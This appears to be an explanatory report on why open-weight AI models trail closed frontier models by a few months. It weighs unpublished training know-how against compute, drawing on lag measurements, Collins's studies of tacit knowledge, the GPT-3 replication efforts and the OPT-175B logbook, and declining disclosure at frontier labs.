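# Talent and unpublished know-how at frontier AI labs as an explanation of the open-weight lag

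## The lag and the know-how explanation

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a developer sets by training. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model, which is then called closed. Others put the weights online for anyone to download. These models are called open-weight, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data or explains the method. The most capable models are closed and come from a few frontier labs, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Open-weight models, the best of which are now mostly Chinese, reach the same level some months later, and this delay is called the open-weight lag.

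One explanation of the lag is that a few small teams at the frontier labs have unpublished know-how about large training runs, the choice of data and reinforcement learning that outsiders cannot easily work out. How much this know-how could explain depends partly on how long the lag is, since a lag of three months leaves less room for hard-won secrets than a lag of a year.

### How large the lag is

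On the newest figures, the leading open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on an index that puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Because the lag is counted to the current date, Kimi's has grown by a day every day since Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, when it was 64 days. Earlier open-weight models had similar lags at launch, from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 130 days for DeepSeek-R1.

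The research group Epoch AI averages the lag over days instead. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent frontier model that was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the group's capabilities index (90% interval 7 to 11), which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months, or about 7 points. But that average included data going back to January 2023, so the two figures are weak evidence that the lag is growing.

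"Not significantly better" is also a generous standard. Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resampled sets of test scores. If the open-weight model's score had to be higher, the lag would be six months instead of four. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by the browser maker Mozilla, argues for open models and gives a lag of about 4.4 months, measured instead by the length of task that a model can complete.

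The estimated lag depends more on the choice of tests than on the statistics. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about 8 months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. The model was only about 2 months behind according to DeepSeek's own published results. In CAISI's evaluation, it scored 90% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, against 91% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On a set of abstract puzzles that the organisers do not publish, it scored 46% against 63%. Across 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026, open models also trailed by less on public tests (roughly 4 to 6 months) than on private ones (roughly 8 to 10 months).

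The most likely reason is that developers of open-weight models tune harder for the public tests. Testers who keep their questions private often run open models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty set-up can lower the score, so some of the difference may be an artefact of the testing. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, suspects that the leading Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than their American rivals do, but calls it naive to attribute their standing to that alone.

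Lambert's larger complaint is that a single number hides which abilities it covers, and the results on cyber skills support him. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used the Chinese model GLM-5.3. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a lag of 4 to 7 months for slightly older models, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. The contrast is clearest for Kimi K3, which was 95 days behind at launch on Raschka's general measure. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In 41 attempts to turn known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the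 target, while the strongest models did so in about 20.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, comes closer to the know-how question. It measures how long an open-weight model takes to match the first model in a new line of progress opened by a frontier lab. It divides the history of language models into three eras and uses new tests for each. OpenAI's o1-preview opened the era of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024, and a revised DeepSeek-R1 matched it 8.5 months later. In the current era, of models that carry out long tasks with tools, catching up took 4.8 or 6 months, depending on which closed model is counted as the first. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era, though a trend based on three points deserves some caution.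 They add that they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work to Kimi K3, which may score higher on their own tests.

All of these figures compare release dates, which can understate a frontier lab's head start because labs have models before they release them. By Cloutier and colleagues' count, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, and they allow for a delay of about 114 days for a more recent Anthropic model. Some models are never released. The know-how explanation depends on when a lab first knew how to make a model, not when it released one. In an upper-end case, adding a delay like GPT-4's to a four-month lag gives a head start of about eleven months, minus the time the open-weight developer took between training and release.

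### How developers make a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer gathers text (18 trillion tokens, or word fragments, for Alibaba's Qwen2.5) and has the model predict each token from those before it. After every batch, a program measures the prediction error, called the loss, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. This continues for weeks or months on thousands of chips. Sometimes the loss jumps suddenly, which is called a loss spike, and the team has to decide whether the run will recover by itself or should go back to a saved copy.

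What the model learns depends heavily on the data mixture, meaning the proportions of web pages, code, mathematics, books and other text. More code leaves less room for everything else. A team also has to decide how strictly to filter the web pages and how often to repeat the best material.

In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well. A programming task, for example, might count as solved when the code passes a set of checks. The developer needs many such tasks, together with the software in which the model can attempt them. The industry calls these packages environments, and many are for sale. Lambert reports that the leading American labs pay very large sums for new environments and that the labs following them buy the same ones later at a steep discount.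 So some of a frontier lab's knowledge of which environments are useful reaches its followers through these purchases, after a delay.

A team can't work out from theory which mixture, settings or grader will work best, so it trains many small models, changing one thing at a time, and projects the results up to full size. The projection can fail because some methods help only small models and others help only large ones. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), most of the compute that AI labs buy goes into experiments. The Chinese open-weight developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI likewise spend far more on experiments than on final training runs.

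A published method usually describes only the version that worked. A team with unpublished know-how about which versions failed could skip those experiments and use the compute elsewhere. Epoch AI interprets the heavy spending at MiniMax and Zhipu as a sign that they still have to do this work despite knowledge leaking from the frontier. That seems right, although some of their experiments are presumably on their own ideas.

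### Codified, secret and tacit knowledge

Some knowledge about training is codified, meaning that it is written down in papers, code or manuals that a competent outsider can use. For example, DeepSeek's GRPO method has a model attempt the same task several times and rewards each attempt according to how it compares with the group's average. Another team can program this from the description.

Secret knowledge could easily be written down, but its owners withhold it. For example, the data mixture of a frontier model would fit on a page, but frontier labs now leave it out of their technical reports. Tacit knowledge is harder to share, even for someone who wants to. An engineer who has watched many training runs may correctly judge from a rising loss curve that a run needs to be stopped. She could explain part of the rule she uses, but a newcomer who applied only that part would still get some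 cases wrong.

The best-known study of tacit know-how, Collins (1974), *The TEA Set*, followed seven British laboratories that had built, or were building, a new gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had first operated the laser in 1968 and kept it classified until announcing it in 1970. When Harry Collins, a sociologist, began his interviews in 1971, articles on the laser were available and more were being published. He found nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone from it. Anyone who had built the simpler version of the laser once could build another in a few days.

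Written information was not enough, partly because the makers did not fully understand their own device. One told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how it worked. Whether a laser worked might depend on an electrical property of its transformer that everybody thought unimportant. For one version, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Another filed them roughly to shape from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

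Collins also found that some scientists deliberately withheld information. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory said that an article should prove you had done the thing but contain "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. When someone fails to copy a result from papers, the papers may therefore lack something nobody could write down or something somebody chose to leave out. In a later article, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) separates this "concealed" knowledge from four kinds that persist even when nobody is hiding anything. In one of these, which is especially easy to picture in an AI lab, the expert does not realise that the newcomer needs telling, and the newcomer does not know what to ask.

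The sapphire of that title is a clearer example. For about twenty years, physicists in Moscow reported that sapphire crystals rang for an extraordinarily long time when struck. Western groups could not get close to the Moscow figures, and some wondered whether the Russians simply had better crystals. In 1998 a team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, without success. He came back in 1999, and after another week they got a reading in the Moscow range. A crystal grown in America gave a similar result, and a member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford without a Russian present. So the difference had been largely in the technique, which people had carried from one lab to another.

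How far this carries over to AI is uncertain. Unlike a laser, a training program can be copied exactly. Once someone adds a good routine to a shared code library, others can use it without having the skill themselves, which is one of the ways Collins describes a difficult skill becoming ordinary. But almost no one outside the frontier labs has attempted a training run as large as theirs, and the judgement calls arise at that scale. In a *Q&A* with Physics Today (2021), Collins compared science to learning a language or a culture. If large-scale training is like that, a team can learn only part of it by reading.

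### Five premises and what they predict

Spelled out, the know-how explanation is a chain:

1. The know-how raises a model's capability substantially.
2. It is not public.
3. Few people hold it.
4. It spreads slowly.
5. Followers lag because they lack it.

All five premises have to hold, and each can fail separately. A trick may be real and closely guarded but barely improve the model. Frontier labs may leave a method unpublished even though other companies have already found it for themselves. Pay gives the third premise some indirect support. Epoch AI estimates that salaries for early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. But a company with more money would probably pay more anyway.

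The evidence seems to count most against the fourth premise. Several labs had reasoning models within months of o1. A small academic team, working from limited public information, came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Cloutier and colleagues write that "nothing stays secret forever". But the premise only requires know-how to spread slowly compared with the frontier's own progress, and a seven-month delay in spreading is enough to produce a seven-month lag.

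Training time is more of a problem for the know-how explanation. Epoch AI points out that a follower who understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release would still have to train one, and uses three months as an illustrative figure. If the lag is four months, that leaves about one month to find out how the model was made. Either followers start work well before the release, using rumours and their own research, or the know-how is not very hard to get. Longer estimates of the lag, based on private tests or counted from when the closed model finished training, leave more time.

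The fifth premise, about what causes the lag, could be false even if the other four were true. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, so even if either company had known everything Anthropic knows, it would still have had less than a tenth of Anthropic's compute budget. The main rival explanations are that followers have less compute, less money in general, or less user data from popular products, or that they train on their rivals' outputs, which helps them get close to a leader but does little to help them overtake it.

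These explanations predict different things. If the missing know-how is secret, a single disclosure (through a paper, a leak or an engineer who remembers the details) should let every competent team with enough compute catch up in about the time it takes to train a model. The gap would then reopen only if the leading labs discovered something else and kept it secret.

If the know-how is tacit, even long, accurate papers with the code attached should help little. A company that hires experienced people from a frontier lab should improve within one or two training runs, while a team that has never worked with such people should stay behind however much it reads.

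If compute causes the lag, neither disclosure nor hiring should be enough to close it. The lag should follow the ratio of leaders' compute to followers' compute. Epoch AI weakly guesses that this ratio has been roughly steady, like the lag. In one estimate based on 809 models, compute also accounts for most of the differences at the frontier.

Hiring is the hardest of these tests to interpret. A new recruit brings both secrets and skill, so a success may not show which was responsible. A company able to outbid OpenAI for its researchers can usually also afford many chips, which could explain the success too. The Glasgow physicists had an American crystal to try, so they could determine whether the Russians had better technique or better crystals. The equivalent test for a hired team would be to train a model with no more compute than the company had before hiring them.

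## Copying GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

In May 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model of its type. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) showed that GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. OpenAI published the model's design and training settings, but not the weights or the software that spread the training across its chips. Anyone trying to copy GPT-3 therefore had a fairly good description of the model but had to work out how to run the training.

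Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, written for Rethink Priorities in 2022, follows the organisations that trained such models. It draws on nine case studies and on interviews or correspondence with about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. Cottier warns that many of his figures are uncertain, with the high end ten times the low end.

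### Who caught up, and when

In December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper, DeepMind finished training Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model that was better than GPT-3. Meta published OPT-175B, the first successful model openly intended as a copy of GPT-3, in May 2022, 23 months after OpenAI's paper.

Those two figures exaggerate the difference, because the seven months are counted to the end of training and the 23 months to publication. Meta's training run ended in January 2022, about 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, while DeepMind didn't publish its paper on Gopher until December 2021. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports that Gopher beat the previous best language models on about 81% of the tasks with comparable results, but DeepMind used nearly twice as much compute as OpenAI had, which presumably explains some of that.

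Several other companies trained models of about this size in the meantime. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, finished one around June 2021 that Cottier rates as similar to GPT-3. He counts nine "GPT-3-like" models before OPT-175B, and their developers made none of the weights widely available. Outsiders therefore waited two years for the weights of a model that a start-up could train after about one. The second year of the lag probably had more to do with companies' release decisions than with missing know-how. Even Meta gave the weights of OPT-175B only to researchers whose applications it approved.

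Meta also started late. Cottier estimates that the project took 78 days to produce a finished model, which puts its start in about October 2021. If so, Meta began trying to copy GPT-3 about 17 months into the 23-month gap, and it published the model about four months after finishing it. The length of the gap is therefore poor evidence of how hard GPT-3 was to copy.

### Compute, expertise and conviction

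Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $12 million on compute for GPT-3's final training run (90% interval $5 million to $33 million), and that Meta spent about $1.7 million on OPT-175B's. Including experiments and failed attempts, the totals were about $49 million and $6 million. Most of the saving came from better hardware. Meta used NVIDIA's A100 chips, which could be up to six times as efficient for this work as the older V100s OpenAI had used. Meta also had a smaller core team, with 11 people to OpenAI's 25.

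Cottier ranks access to compute as the main obstacle for followers, and expertise in machine learning and engineering as the second. He thinks data and new ideas were minor obstacles, because text was cheap to collect and most of the ideas were public. In an average project, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries and about 31 times as much as gathering the raw text.

But cost is not a good measure of how hard something is to get. Cottier accepts this for talent, since salaries don't reflect the difficulty of finding people who have already trained a large model. He thinks a core team needed at least two years of such experience between them. The same applies to data, because collecting text may be cheap even if few people know which text to use.

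EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective founded to copy GPT-3, provides the best evidence for the view that compute was the main obstacle. It could not get enough chips for a full-sized copy, and in February 2022 it released a model with 20 billion parameters instead. Sid Black, who did most of the work, told Cottier that there was perhaps a 40 to 50% chance that the team had the skills for a full-sized copy. Cottier thought this estimate was overconfident, because the team had never faced the problems that come up at full size.

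Published details helped these projects, but only by weeks or months. Cottier estimates that EleutherAI saved about a month by using GPT-3's published settings instead of searching for its own. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by about two weeks. Stella Biderman, another leading contributor, said that EleutherAI's team also "spent a lot of time talking to researchers" at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere. Collins's laser builders had learned in much the same way, although EleutherAI's members had also trained several smaller models themselves.

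The delays at DeepMind and Google are harder to explain by a lack of compute or skill. Cottier argues that both already had the engineers, chips and data for a GPT-3, and lacked only the conviction that such a model would be useful enough to justify the cost. OpenAI had published evidence for this in January 2020, in a paper on "scaling laws", which showed that a model's prediction error falls predictably as developers add parameters, data and compute. GPT-3 then showed that the improvement was useful in practice. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that labs like Google "clearly had the resources" earlier, but that she did not know whether building such a model would have been a priority. Google took an estimated 18 months to surpass GPT-3, with PaLM. Cottier guesses that GPT-3 brought forward the work of both labs by about six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months.

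If Cottier is right, much of the leader's advantage over these two labs was knowing that a large investment in training would succeed. That is very hard to keep secret after releasing the product, because the product is the evidence. It also cannot explain much of the lag today, when every serious follower believes in training large models. This kind of advantage could matter again when a lab finds a new way to make progress, as OpenAI did with o1, because followers may not take the idea seriously until they see it work.

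DeepMind may have had help catching up with Gopher, though. Geoffrey Irving, the last-named author of the Gopher paper, had moved there from OpenAI in October 2019. He told Cottier that DeepMind began scaling up language models for AI safety research soon after he joined, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". So DeepMind, the fastest follower, had started before the GPT-3 paper came out. It is unclear how much skill and how much conviction Irving brought with him.

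### How skill substitutes for compute

Cottier also built a simple model of how far a skilled team can make a compute budget go. Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ floating-point operations. At the list price of an A100 from Google's cloud service in 2022, that much calculation would have cost about $0.82 million if the chips had always run at their theoretical maximum speed and the team had needed no experiments. A real project costs

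$0.82 million × K × D / U

where U is hardware utilisation, K is total compute divided by the compute of the final run, and D is the price paid as a fraction of the list price. Cottier calls U / (K × D) the talent factor. A team can afford GPT-3 if its talent factor is at least $0.82 million divided by its budget.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that a team gets in practice. The model is too big for one chip, so engineers split it across many, and chips sit idle until they receive results from others. An experienced team divides the work so that chips spend less time idle. Meta reached 147 trillion operations per second per chip, or 47% of the 312 trillion maximum, and EleutherAI reached about 38%.

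K is high when a team has to run many experiments or restart failed runs, so unpublished knowledge of what doesn't work would mainly lower K. D depends less on skill. Cottier sets it at 0.3 for a company that owns its chips and 0.63 for one that rents them on a one-year contract, and assumes the most skilled teams tend to work at companies with their own data centres.

| Compute budget | Factor needed | U | K | D | Factor reached | Who could reach it |
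|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.82 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.83 | Only the top AI labs |
| $3 million | 0.27 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.29 | A start-up with at least $10 million and four engineers with a year's experience each |
| $10 million | 0.082 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.095 | About four people with two years' experience between them |

The top lab's factor is almost nine times the small team's. About twofold of that gap comes from cheaper chips, which are an advantage of wealth, and the remaining fourfold comes from better utilisation and fewer experiments. On these numbers, skill is worth a lot, but a follower could make up for it by spending four times as much on compute. Waiting for the next generation of chips could also be enough, since moving from the V100 to the A100 could cut costs up to sixfold.

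Even fourfold may be too high. Cottier chose K = 2 for the top labs partly because a researcher at one lab doubted that anyone could do better, and he thought reaching it required knowing almost exactly how to succeed at the first attempt. Yet Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) estimate in *OPT* that experiments, smaller comparison models and downtime only roughly doubled the cost of OPT-175B, Meta's first model of this design at that size. EleutherAI's K was lower still, at about 1.5, although Biderman thought the team "probably got a bit lucky".

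The model also applies only to copying an existing system. A follower in 2021 knew GPT-3's size, most of its settings and roughly how well it performed. A team trying to beat the frontier has none of this information, so it probably needs many more experiments, and knowing which ones to skip is more valuable. Another limitation is that the model assumes money can always replace skill, but a team that cannot diagnose a failing run may spend more and still fail.

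### The OPT-175B logbook

Meta's run shows in unusual detail what the skill consists of. In *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, Meta AI announced that it was releasing all its notes, including the full logbook. On-call engineers wrote the 114-page logbook while they kept the run going from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. Glenn Lockwood calculates in *OPT-175B*, from the published speed, that the training made progress for only 52 to 59% of that time, depending on whether the run lasted 63 days or the 56 that one of its leaders gave. The rest was downtime or work that the team later threw away. Counting that lost time, Meta used only about a quarter of its chips' theoretical capacity, compared with the 47% it reported for when they were running.

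Hardware failures caused much of the trouble. Zhang and colleagues report at least 35 manual restarts and more than 100 replaced machines in two months of training on 992 chips. From the difference between those two figures, they estimate that the system also restarted itself more than 70 times. For a manual restart, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last saved copy. This is tedious, but a competent engineer could do it from written instructions.

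Handling unstable training took more judgement. Several times the loss rose and did not come back down. The team found that it could usually save the run by restarting from an earlier copy of the model and lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. It had to decide how far back to go, because a copy that seemed fine might still fail in the same way.

The engineers found two warning signs. When the loss diverged, the signals in the model's last layer shot up in size. At about the same time, a scaling factor that keeps very small numbers from rounding to zero in low-precision arithmetic crashed to zero. So the engineers chose copies where this factor was still at least 1 and after which the signals would shrink instead of growing without limit. Zhang and colleagues plot the learning rates the team ended up using, but give no formula for choosing them.

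Other attempts were closer to trial and error. The team switched to a simpler method of updating the parameters, saw progress stall, and switched back. Resetting the scaling factor rescued some runs but not others. A newer version of Megatron, NVIDIA's public training software, relieved some of the pressure in the last layer and made training faster. Early in the run, the team cut the maximum size of a single update from 1.0 to 0.3, which helped. DeepMind had made almost the same change for Gopher, from 1 to 0.25, and the Gopher paper mentions it in one sentence of its description of the training method.

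An ordinary paper would probably give the size of the model, the planned learning rates, the data sources and the number of chips. It would leave out the restarts, the failed change of method, the choice of saved copies and the hours that engineers spent on them. Zhang and colleagues write that such details are "generally omitted from previous publications", and suggest that the reason is the cost of testing them rather than secrecy. A team that makes several changes during a run can't tell which of them worked without repeating parts of it, which would be far too expensive.

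Meta was willing to share everything, and its engineers could describe what they had done, but like the laser builder with four conflicting theories, they did not fully know why it had worked. This kind of know-how is neither clearly secret nor clearly tacit. A lab with much more compute could repeat the experiment and find out why it worked, so some of what looks like an advantage in know-how may come from an earlier advantage in compute.

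Training smaller models had not fully prepared the team. The abstract of a talk about OPT-175B for the engineering conference series @Scale includes among its lessons the limits of applying results from small experiments to a full-sized run. Meta had already trained models of this design with up to 13 billion parameters, but it still had to intervene dozens of times when training the 175-billion-parameter model.

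Zhang and colleagues found that without examples in the prompt, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 tasks and did worse on three. With examples, it lagged on average. Cottier initially counted it as a successful copy because its average score was only about 2% lower. He later wrote that he would probably no longer do so, after readers told him that people who had used both models found OPT-175B much worse.

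Since Meta followed most of GPT-3's published settings and used a model of the same size, the training data is an obvious possible cause of the gap. Meta had about 180 billion tokens for a run planned at 300 billion, so some text had to repeat. It also left out parts of the Pile, a public dataset, partly because they made small test runs unstable. Meta may therefore have given up useful data because it did not know how to keep training stable with it. This is only a guess, as nobody has retrained OPT-175B on OpenAI's data, but it gives reason to doubt that data was a minor obstacle.

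### Training a GPT-3-level model today

Copying GPT-3 became much easier soon after Meta finished. In March 2022, DeepMind published new scaling laws which implied that developers had been making their models too big and training them on too little text. Cottier used these laws to estimate that a model with about 15 billion parameters, trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens, could match GPT-3 with a third of the compute. At 2022 prices, training it would have cost about $0.3 million on a company's own chips or $1 million on rented ones.

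On a thousand of NVIDIA's H100s, the chip that followed the A100, the same run would take about three days at 40% utilisation. That is roughly 74,000 chip-hours, or about $220,000 at $3 an hour, excluding experiments. Better data and training methods since 2022 should reduce the cost further. Few developers would repeat the run, because they can download far better models for free.

Software now does much of what Meta's engineers did by hand when they trained OPT-175B. A June 2026 talk on sam.onl compares that model with Meta's later Llama 3 405B, which had 419 failures in 54 days on about 16,000 chips. Automation handled 99% of them, leaving about four for people. OPT-175B needed at least 35 manual restarts on a cluster one-sixteenth the size. Developers also have better ways to prevent unstable training, including one that Moonshot AI used for Kimi K2.

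Newcomers can also learn more from other people's runs. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists public logbooks, including Meta's and those of BLOOM, an open model of similar size from 2022, and calls them one of the best sources on training instability and choosing settings. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) is a set of course slides for people who know supercomputers but may never have trained a large language model. It covers hardware failures, saved copies and automatic restarts, with advice from runs on the laboratory's own machines. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind no longer publish many of the details that followers had in 2020 and 2021.

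## What OpenAI and Google DeepMind stopped publishing

Meta's engineers could take most of the settings for OPT-175B from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. OpenAI published no such settings for GPT-4 in 2023, and Google DeepMind has since made it harder for its researchers to publish work that could help competitors. If secret knowledge is a main cause of the lag, the lag should have grown as the labs disclosed less.

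### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

Brown and colleagues listed GPT-3's number of layers (96), layer width, learning rate and number of tokens per batch (3.2 million), and gave the same details for seven smaller models. They also published the data mixture, which shows how they rated each source. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, made up 82% of the filtered text but only 60% of the text used in training. WebText2, a smaller set of web pages that they considered better, made up 4% of the filtered text and 22% of the text used in training. During training, GPT-3 went through WebText2 almost three times and through less than half of Common Crawl.

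Another lab could copy those proportions but not all of the text, because the paper describes two sets of books, which made up 16% of the mixture, only as "internet-based books corpora". The paper is more open about a mistake, disclosing that a bug had left some test questions in the training data and that training the model again would have cost too much.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size and design, the hardware, the compute, the training method and how OpenAI built the dataset. OpenAI's stated reasons were "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It did disclose that GPT-4 was a transformer, the standard design for language models, and that it had trained the model on public and licensed data and then used reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI also planned to share more details with outside parties, who would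 advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

OpenAI did describe one result that a competitor would have liked to reproduce. Shortly after GPT-4's training run started, its researchers predicted the final loss from much smaller models, using the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is the loss, C is the compute and c is the loss that would remain however much compute they used. They trained the small models by the same method as GPT-4, found the values of a, b and c that best fitted the results, and read off the loss at GPT-4's compute. None of the small models had used more than a ten-thousandth of that compute, yet the prediction was very accurate. From models with up to a thousandth of the compute, they also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems. Those predictions were nearly all good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected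 on the easiest group of problems.

OpenAI explained that a training run as large as GPT-4's leaves little room for tuning the model by trial and error. Meta's team had found the same a year earlier, when its small models failed to prepare it for the problems of a full-sized run. OpenAI had apparently solved a closely related problem, but it published only the evidence of success. Its chart sets GPT-4's compute to 1, so readers can judge how accurately OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from small runs but cannot learn how much compute it used. The useful know-how is in the "infrastructure and optimization methods" that make small runs a reliable guide to large ones, and OpenAI does not describe them.

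### What OpenAI discloses about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a very long system card, a document on how a developer tested a model and what risks it found. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data and training in two general paragraphs. OpenAI says it used diverse, filtered datasets and taught the model to reason before answering with reinforcement learning. Elsewhere in the card, it credits better behaviour partly to changes in the pretraining data and in how it graded the model during reinforcement learning, but it does not give a recipe for either.

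European law now requires OpenAI to disclose a little more. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI's form for the EU's AI Act, gives the amount of data only in broad bands. For text, OpenAI ticked the highest band, more than 10 trillion tokens. Common Crawl is the only large public dataset named. OpenAI also used conversations from products such as ChatGPT, text generated by its own earlier models (including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6), and examples of office work that it created with experienced professionals. In the field for private datasets from other companies, which have to be listed only if they are publicly known, OpenAI entered "N/A".

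A follower can learn from this which kinds of data OpenAI thought worth having. But the form does not require the data mixture, so the follower cannot tell whether code made up 5% of the text or 50%. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, but an outsider would also need the type of chip, the length of the run and the utilisation to work out the compute.

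| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | Withheld | Not given |
| Design | Layers, widths and other settings | A transformer | Not given |
| Compute | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | Withheld | Not given |
| Hardware | V100 chips | Withheld | More than 100,000 GPUs |
| Training text | 300 billion tokens | Withheld | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Data mixture | Share of each of five sources | Public and licensed data | Kinds of source, without shares |
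| Reinforcement learning | None | From human feedback | Used to teach reasoning |
| Admitted mistakes or failures | Test questions left in the data | Part of one test set left in the data | Safety failures, in detail |

Even in 2020, OpenAI did not report restarts and abandoned changes like those in Meta's logbook. It later stopped publishing its settings and data mixture, which a competent team could have copied, but it had never published a record of how engineers keep a training run going.

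### Google DeepMind's rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Investing.com's summary of the report, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), said the rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. DeepMind defended the changes, saying it remained committed to advancing research while balancing strategic and competitive interests.

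Managers blocked some papers. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* describes these as papers with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of models, or with comparisons that made Gemini look bad. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Only some of this work would help anyone build a model. A paper showing that Gemini performs worse than a rival is embarrassing, but a follower could run the same comparison.

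When a paper does contain a useful method, the six-month embargo is longer than the three- or four-month open-weight lag. If Google already uses the method in a Gemini model when its researchers finish the paper, an open-weight developer will usually have matched that model before the embargo ends and it can read the paper. The developer therefore either did not need the method or got it some other way.

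DeepMind also delayed publication before these rules existed. It published its paper on Gopher about a year after it finished training the model. Delay seems to have become a policy only later, with competition as the stated reason.

A lab can publish as many papers as before on biology, robotics and safety while withholding the few that explain how it trains its best model, so a count of DeepMind's papers is not enough to show how much it has cut back. In 2022 DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, behind only Meta and the rest of Google, according to figures from the search start-up Zeta Alpha cited by the news site Sifted. The same share in a later year would not show that DeepMind was still publishing its training methods.

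Safety documents have sometimes come late too. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a summary of a model's testing and limitations. A spokesperson said on 2 April 2025 that one was "forthcoming", but Google had not published it a week later. OpenAI had published the card for its Deep Research system weeks after the release. These delays matter for oversight, but a lab trying to catch up would have learned little about training from either card.

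### Measuring the decline

The most systematic evidence comes from an annual index by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators: 34 on the data, compute and other resources used to build a company's main model, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on how people get and use it. The researchers ask each company for a report, look for the information themselves if it doesn't send one, and let companies respond to their scores.

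The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 41 in the latest edition, from December 2025. OpenAI lost 14 points that year, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. Meta, which had come first in 2023, lost 29.

Some of the fall comes from changes in the index. In 2025 the team replaced indicators and raised the standard for several others (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. The high 2024 average owed much to these reports, in which companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. But some of the decline is real. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute (about twice that of GPT-3) in 2024 but not in 2025.

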